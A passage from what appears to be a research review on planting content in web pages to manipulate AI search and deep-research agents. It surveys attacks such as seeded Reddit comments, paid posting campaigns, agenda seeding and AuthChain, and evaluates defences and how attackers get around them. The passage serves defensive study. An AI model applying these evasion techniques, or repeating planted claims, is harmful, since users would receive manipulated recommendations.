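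The Pravda citations mostly fit the second explanation too. The network owns its websites, so it doesn't need permission to publish. However, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, DFRLab, found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in X's Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts. Those links could have carried the network's claims onto pages that AI tools use more often. DFRLab raised this concern but didn't show that the links caused the chatbots' answers.

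The supplement forum fits both explanations. Users can add text to Reddit threads that AI tools may retrieve, and there is little reliable evidence about many of the compounds discussed in those threads. The simulated supplement attack had the same two features, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations either.

The clearest real example of an open page affecting a well-covered subject is Google's AI Overviews recommending glue in pizza sauce in 2024. Zhang and colleagues trace this to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. There are many pizza recipes online, so a lack of other pages can't explain the answer. Nobody planted the joke to influence AI, and the incident predates current tools, so it is weak evidence of how often they make such mistakes.

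Evidence that editing a heavily used page can influence answers on well-covered subjects, such as dating apps, therefore comes mainly from simulations. A live test could show whether planted content works because it is on a page that agents already retrieve or because few other pages cover the subject. Researchers could publish the same harmless claim as a new article and as a comment on a frequently retrieved thread, once for a well-covered subject and once for an obscure one. If the comment did much better than the article on the well-covered subject, its placement on the existing page would be the likely reason. If both worked only on the obscure subject, the lack of competing pages would matter more.

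## Which defences have been tested and what they cost

Most defences against planted text either have a clear drawback or fail against an attacker who prepares for them. Luo and colleagues found that only 14 of 34 studies tested any defence, and that eight of those relied on prompts or surface features of the text. Almost none used an attacker who knew about the defence.

### A few guarded sources or many open ones?

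An AI company whose agents rely on 20 publishers can check them much more carefully than it could check 6,000 websites, and publishers with editors have procedures for correcting mistakes. But if many reports depend on one source, a single error or manipulative edit can reach all of them. Relying on few sources also means users see a narrower range of opinion and experience.

Suppose 1,000 reports all use one source, which has a 1% chance of carrying planted text. The text then has a 1% chance of reaching all 1,000 reports, so it reaches ten on average. If the reports are instead split evenly among 100 sources, each with an independent 1% chance of carrying planted text, the average is still ten, but there is almost no chance that planted text reaches every report.

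Using more sources therefore makes a disaster less likely but doesn't reduce the average harm. Using fewer sources reduces the average harm only if those sources are better protected than the ones they replace. The protection may need to be much better, because an attacker who gets text into the shared source reaches 100 times as many reports.

A site's popularity doesn't provide that protection. Reuters and Reddit are both popular, but only Reddit lets outsiders add text. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025), by Mochizuki and colleagues, proposes classifying cited publishers by their "content-injection barrier", which resembles a publication barrier but applies to types of publisher. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) uses the same idea to map where attacks are possible, but doesn't measure how often they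 succeed.

Guarded sources also leave things out. An internet provider's website is the official source on how to cancel its service, but it is unlikely to mention that customers spend two hours on the phone to do it. An agent could avoid both problems by using several well-guarded publishers that do their own reporting, if any cover the subject.

### Blocking user-generated sites

An agent can avoid planted comments by not reading sites where anyone can comment. Zhang and colleagues tested this by filtering Co-STORM's search results to exclude the eight platforms they had counted as user-generated. They ran all 176 of their questions with and without the filter.

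| Average per question | No block | Eight platforms blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Different pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| User-generated pages retrieved | 2.1 | 0 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words in the report | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of source text (higher is more varied) | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Blocking the eight platforms stops Zhang and colleagues' simulated attack by design, because every target page was on one of them. With the block, the quality score for reports fell by 0.04 on a scale that spans four points, and the researchers give no margin of error. This is little support for the claim in their abstract that the block degrades the quality of reports.

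They reply that the kind of source a report uses barely affects its scores. A language model, Prometheus-7B, graded each report on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the researchers think these grades mainly reflect how well the agent's own model writes. That is plausible, but it also weakens their conclusion. If losing first-hand experience doesn't change the score, the score can't show whether blocking did harm. The clearest measured drawback is that the agent read 18% fewer pages and didn't run extra searches to replace them.

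A more informative test would use questions whose answers depend on experience, such as how long it really takes to cancel a contract. People who know the answers could then check which useful facts the blocking removed. Researchers could also replace each blocked page with the next search result, which might recover some of the lost coverage.

Any list of blocked sites will also be incomplete. Sample reports in the same paper cite Xfinity's customer forum and Yelp, which also carry posts by ordinary users but were not on the list. Blocking sites might hurt OmniThink more than Co-STORM, since OmniThink retrieves fewer pages and a larger share of them are user-generated.

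### Looking for signs of planted text

A filter could instead keep forums and remove only suspicious posts. Older poisoning attacks often used strings of words that a computer had optimised to rank well in search results. These strings look garbled, so a filter can catch them by discarding text with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it.

Zhang and colleagues tested three detectors of this general kind on 300 real snippets with planted text added and 300 real snippets of similar length without it. The detectors had AUROC scores of 0.615, 0.650 and 0.675, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The snippets with planted text were also more fluent, so a filter that discarded the least fluent text would tend to remove the unaltered snippets and keep the ones with planted text.

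Reversing the filter would help a little. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.675 could catch about half of the planted snippets, but it would also flag about a quarter of the honest ones. If one snippet in 100 is planted, about 98% of the flagged snippets would be honest. GPT-4o-mini wrote the planted text, so the result may differ for comments written by people.

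A language model could judge each snippet instead. Zhang and colleagues calculate that screening only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, and screening every page would add 33% to 61%. These figures don't measure how many planted comments the model would catch.

Luo and colleagues measured the accuracy of a detector that looked for commands to an AI. It caught every page that contained one and flagged no honest pages. It had no effect on agenda seeding, in which planted pages promote an invented performance measure without giving any instructions. It also made the models process about 69% more text.

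### Comparing finished reports

Zhang and colleagues conclude that filtering out reports that look unusual doesn't work as a defence against manipulation. They compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. For Co-STORM, the average similarity in meaning was 0.857, where 1 means identical. Pairs of clean reports on the same topic were less similar, at 0.723. The other two agents showed the same pattern.

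The comparison can't establish that, because the clean pairs answered different questions. Most of the questions were rewordings of each other, but some asked about different things. The right baseline is two clean reports on the same question. A score of 0.857 would be a warning sign if those typically scored 0.95, but the manipulated reports would look normal if they scored 0.86.

Even with a better baseline, overall similarity is probably the wrong thing to measure, because an invented restaurant may take up only one sentence in a 500-word report. A better check would be whether a recommendation disappears when the agent runs again without one of its sources. That would need extra runs, and it would also flag good recommendations that appear on only one page.

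### Why more citations need not mean more evidence

Many defences check whether several sources agree, but sources that copy each other add little evidence. A standard statistical formula shows how quickly the benefit of adding sources shrinks.

Suppose n reviewers each estimate a phone's battery life. Their errors have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of r. The variance of the average estimate is

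(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the reviewers were independent, r would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/n. The effective number of independent reviewers is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Number of sources | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 1 |

If the correlation between sources is 0.5, ten sources provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more sources can never raise that number above two. A report with 30 citations would then have only slightly more evidence than one with five.

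The formula assumes that every source is equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation, which is rarely true of web pages. None of the audits or attack studies estimates r for real citations, so 0.5 is only an illustration. The effective number of sources calculated from the Herfindahl–Hirschman index doesn't solve this problem, because it treats every site as independent.

An attacker can easily exploit a system that counts pages. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14, and the vendor published 13 posts on five platforms, all based on the same invented material. If three independent reviewers contradicted those posts, a count of pages would favour the vendor by 13 to 3. A count of independent origins would instead favour the reviewers by 3 to 1, but it is hard to work out which pages share an origin.

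### Combining answers from separate pages

Robust aggregation limits the influence of each page. Luo and colleagues describe one such system, RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each retrieved page separately and then combines the answers. If the number of planted pages stays below a set threshold, its designers can guarantee that those pages have only a limited effect.

In principle, this method should work against an attack on one popular thread. If ten pages answer a question about dating apps and one recommends an invented app, that app gets one vote out of ten. But a good local restaurant that only one page mentions also gets one vote, so the method could remove the unusual recommendations that make forums useful.

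Robust aggregation assumes that most retrieved pages are honest, but coordinated pages can make that assumption false. Its guarantee also covers only one round of searching. In a deep-research agent, a planted page can change the next query and bring in more planted pages. Luo and colleagues found that tests of defences at this stage of deep research had mainly used verification prompts, so it isn't clear how well aggregation would work there.

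Other defences have the model weigh the evidence. InstructRAG has it write out its reasons, and Astute RAG has it resolve conflicts between the retrieved pages and what it learned in training. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes AuthChain, an attack on both that plants documents with a connected argument and apparent endorsements from authorities. Against InstructRAG, its success rate was 10.5% to 12.0% higher than that of an earlier poisoning method across three sets of questions. The researchers attribute this to the planted documents giving the model better reasons to accept them. Having a model weigh arguments can therefore lead it to accept false documents that are well argued.

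### Scoring the authority of sources

An agent could also give more weight to sources that other documents support. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) adapts PageRank, the method Google used to rank pages by the links pointing to them. A language model compares documents and links a newer one to an older one if the newer one continues the same discussion. A document gets a higher score if high-scoring documents link to it. The full method also lowers the scores of old documents and raises those of authors whose earlier work scored well.

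The researchers tested the links alone on a standard set of questions, with one to five planted documents per question. Accuracy improved by about 10% to 15% in most cases. They then tried five questions about hacker groups on a collection of about 300 excerpts, with ten planted passages per question. The system answered four correctly and declined to answer the fifth because it found only planted passages.

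In two of the four correct cases, the source with the highest score was Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit. It scored 0.92 and 0.85, compared with 0.31 and 0.33 for the best planted passages. Authority scoring therefore protects against a new page by an unknown author, but an attacker's edit to a Wikipedia article might inherit much of the article's score.

In another example, an attacker wrote on their blog that a web address was harmless, then used it to spread malicious software. The system repeated this claim when it didn't have the scores, but with them it replied that it didn't know, because no high-scoring source covered the subject.

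An honest researcher who is first to report a new threat would face the same obstacle. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't measure how often the method suppresses accurate new reports. They also assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the scores. An attacker who knows about them could publish many documents that support each other.

### Telling the agent to check

Developers can add a verification prompt, an instruction to be suspicious and look for independent evidence. This works only if the model follows the instruction and independent evidence exists. Prompts don't always change how models treat sources. In tests by Khan and colleagues, telling models not to favour any news outlet had little effect.

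Bi and colleagues added a verification prompt to their shopping test, which used ten models and invented brands. Among agents that saw an invented brand, the share that found independent evidence about it rose from about 2% to 17%, and agents recommended the brand less often.

| How the planted pages presented the claim | Recommended the brand, normal prompt | Recommended the brand, verification prompt |
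|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 43% | 29% |
| Plausible guide or ranking | 48% | 36% |
| Apparent supporting evidence | 51% | 39% |

The effect varied greatly between models. For bare assertions, Kimi-K3's rate fell from 37.5% to 10.9%, while GPT-5.6-sol's stayed at 33.3%.

The detailed figures suggest that checking usually worked when it happened, but agents that had accepted an invented brand seldom checked. In 23 runs with the prompt, an agent first accepted an invented brand and later found independent evidence about it. It dropped the brand in 17 of those runs (74%). The sample is small and leaves out GPT-5.6-sol because its logs didn't show its reasoning before the final answer. Bi and colleagues instead conclude that the prompt rarely turns verification into a corrected answer, and Luo and colleagues repeat this.

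The prompt also made agents do more work. They made an average of 1.8 more searches and page visits per question and processed 24.5% more text. The increase in text ranged from 8.6% for GLM-5.2 to 52.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The answers of all ten models also became less useful, by 0.01 to 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 2. But when there were no planted pages, average usefulness didn't change, though it fell slightly for five models and rose slightly for four. The language model that judged usefulness wasn't told which brands were invented, so it may have marked down answers for leaving out products that don't exist. The real loss of usefulness could therefore be smaller than the measured one.

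Explicit reasoning also helped in the two models Bi and colleagues tested. With the verification prompt in place, turning it on reduced the rate at which Qwen3.8-27B recommended invented brands from 43.3% to 23.5%, and Kimi-K3's rate from 30.1% to 21.3%.

### Defences against planted ideas

Most defences were less effective in the agenda-seeding experiment. Luo and colleagues tested four of them with Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each figure in the two middle columns is based on 160 runs.

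| Defence | Best product chosen, no attack | Attacker's product chosen, under attack | Text processed per run without attack (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.0% | 10,400 |
| Detecting instructions | 100% | 20.0% | 17,600 |
| Keeping searches close to the question | 100% | 20.0% | 10,300 |
| Verification prompt | 86.2% | 8.8% | 10,700 |
| Provenance tagging | 100% | 15.0% | 10,500 |

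The verification prompt had the largest effect, but it worked mainly by making the agents less likely to pick any product. Without an attack, the agents failed to pick the best product in 22 runs, and picked nothing in 20 of them. Under attack, they picked nothing in 22.5% of runs and the best product in 66.2%, down from 73.1%.

A missing recommendation does less harm than a bad one, so the prompt may still be worthwhile for medicines or investments. For ordinary shopping, losing about one answer in seven is a serious drawback. Luo and colleagues ran all the models with their reasoning mode off, so both the benefit and the drawback could differ in practice.

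**Keeping searches close to the question.** This defence assumes that planted ideas lead an agent away from what the user asked. Pan and colleagues repeated the original question to their agent whenever it planned follow-up searches. On ten questions, the weighted share of report claims that matched planted documents fell from 38.5% to 18.3%. The reports' usefulness score rose from 0.50 to 0.62, perhaps because the agent stayed on the subject.

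Luo and colleagues instead discarded any follow-up search whose meaning was too far from the question. This removed 39.2% of searches for the invented measure and 9.1% of normal searches, but it didn't change how often the attacker's product won. Most searches for the invented measure passed the filter because it describes how well a battery copes with sudden loads, which is relevant to a question about batteries. The agents also often found the planted pages in the first round, before the filter applied.

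The two results are compatible because both the attacks and the methods differed. Reminding an agent of the question can change what it decides to search for, while a filter can only remove searches the agent has already written. But ten questions are too few to show that the reminder works reliably.

**Provenance tagging.** Luo and colleagues designed this method to detect when a single site has introduced an idea. If the agent searches for a named concept that only one site has mentioned, the software labels the resulting pages as dependent on that site. The agent may read them but mustn't base its conclusion on them alone. This makes sense because every page found by searching for an invented measure will mention it, which doesn't show that the measure matters.

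Tagging prevented eight of the 32 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, with almost no downside. The software applied a label in only 21.2% of the attacked runs. It often missed the others because the agent had already found the relevant pages without searching for the measure by name. An attacker could also get around tagging by mentioning the measure on a second site. Against that version of the attack, tagging reduced the success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%. Counting sites is therefore a weak test of whether sources are independent, for the same reason that counting citations is.

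### Proposals that nobody has tested

Liu and colleagues suggest limiting how much any one site can contribute to an answer, ranking very recent user-generated pages lower, and looking for suspicious timing. They say they haven't tested any of these ideas.

A limit on each site's share would do little against one altered Reddit thread, which needs to be cited only once to have an effect. It could help against a flood of articles on one platform, but the $14 vendor already used five platforms. Liu and colleagues also warn that a limit could worsen answers to narrow questions that depend on a specialised source. For example, if someone asks whether a regulator has approved a drug, the regulator's own website should probably dominate the answer.

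Timing could reveal some campaigns, such as the vendor's, whose posts all appeared within half an hour. But honest news sites also publish similar stories within minutes of an event, so timing alone is not enough evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest combining it with account history and duplicated text, and they note that the rates of detection and false alarms are unknown.

Luo and colleagues propose checking who owns related sites, when a claim first appeared and how a page has changed. An edit history could show that a product's name was added yesterday to a four-year-old discussion. They also suggest fetching cited pages again from another location to catch websites that show AI agents different text from what they show people.

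### How companies and platforms have responded

Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the operators of all ten AI search tools they studied. The operators of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's AI search, Doubao, Qwen and Kimi acknowledged the report and indicated that they would consider the recommendations when improving their products. This does not commit them to any particular defence.

An AI company can change its sources without announcing a defence, as ChatGPT's move towards official and licensed sources shows. ChatGPT may still read forums that it no longer cites.

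Websites can remove planted text before any agent reads it. Reddit removes spam itself but also depends on volunteer moderators in each community. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Corsi and colleagues, who found much more community moderation in highly organised parts of Reddit, while other communities consistently voted up unreliable content. An AI company that treats all of Reddit as equally safe or unsafe would miss this difference.

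Wikipedia presents a different problem because an editor can change existing text, while a Reddit user can usually only add a comment to someone else's thread. Other editors can reverse a bad change, but an agent may read the page first.
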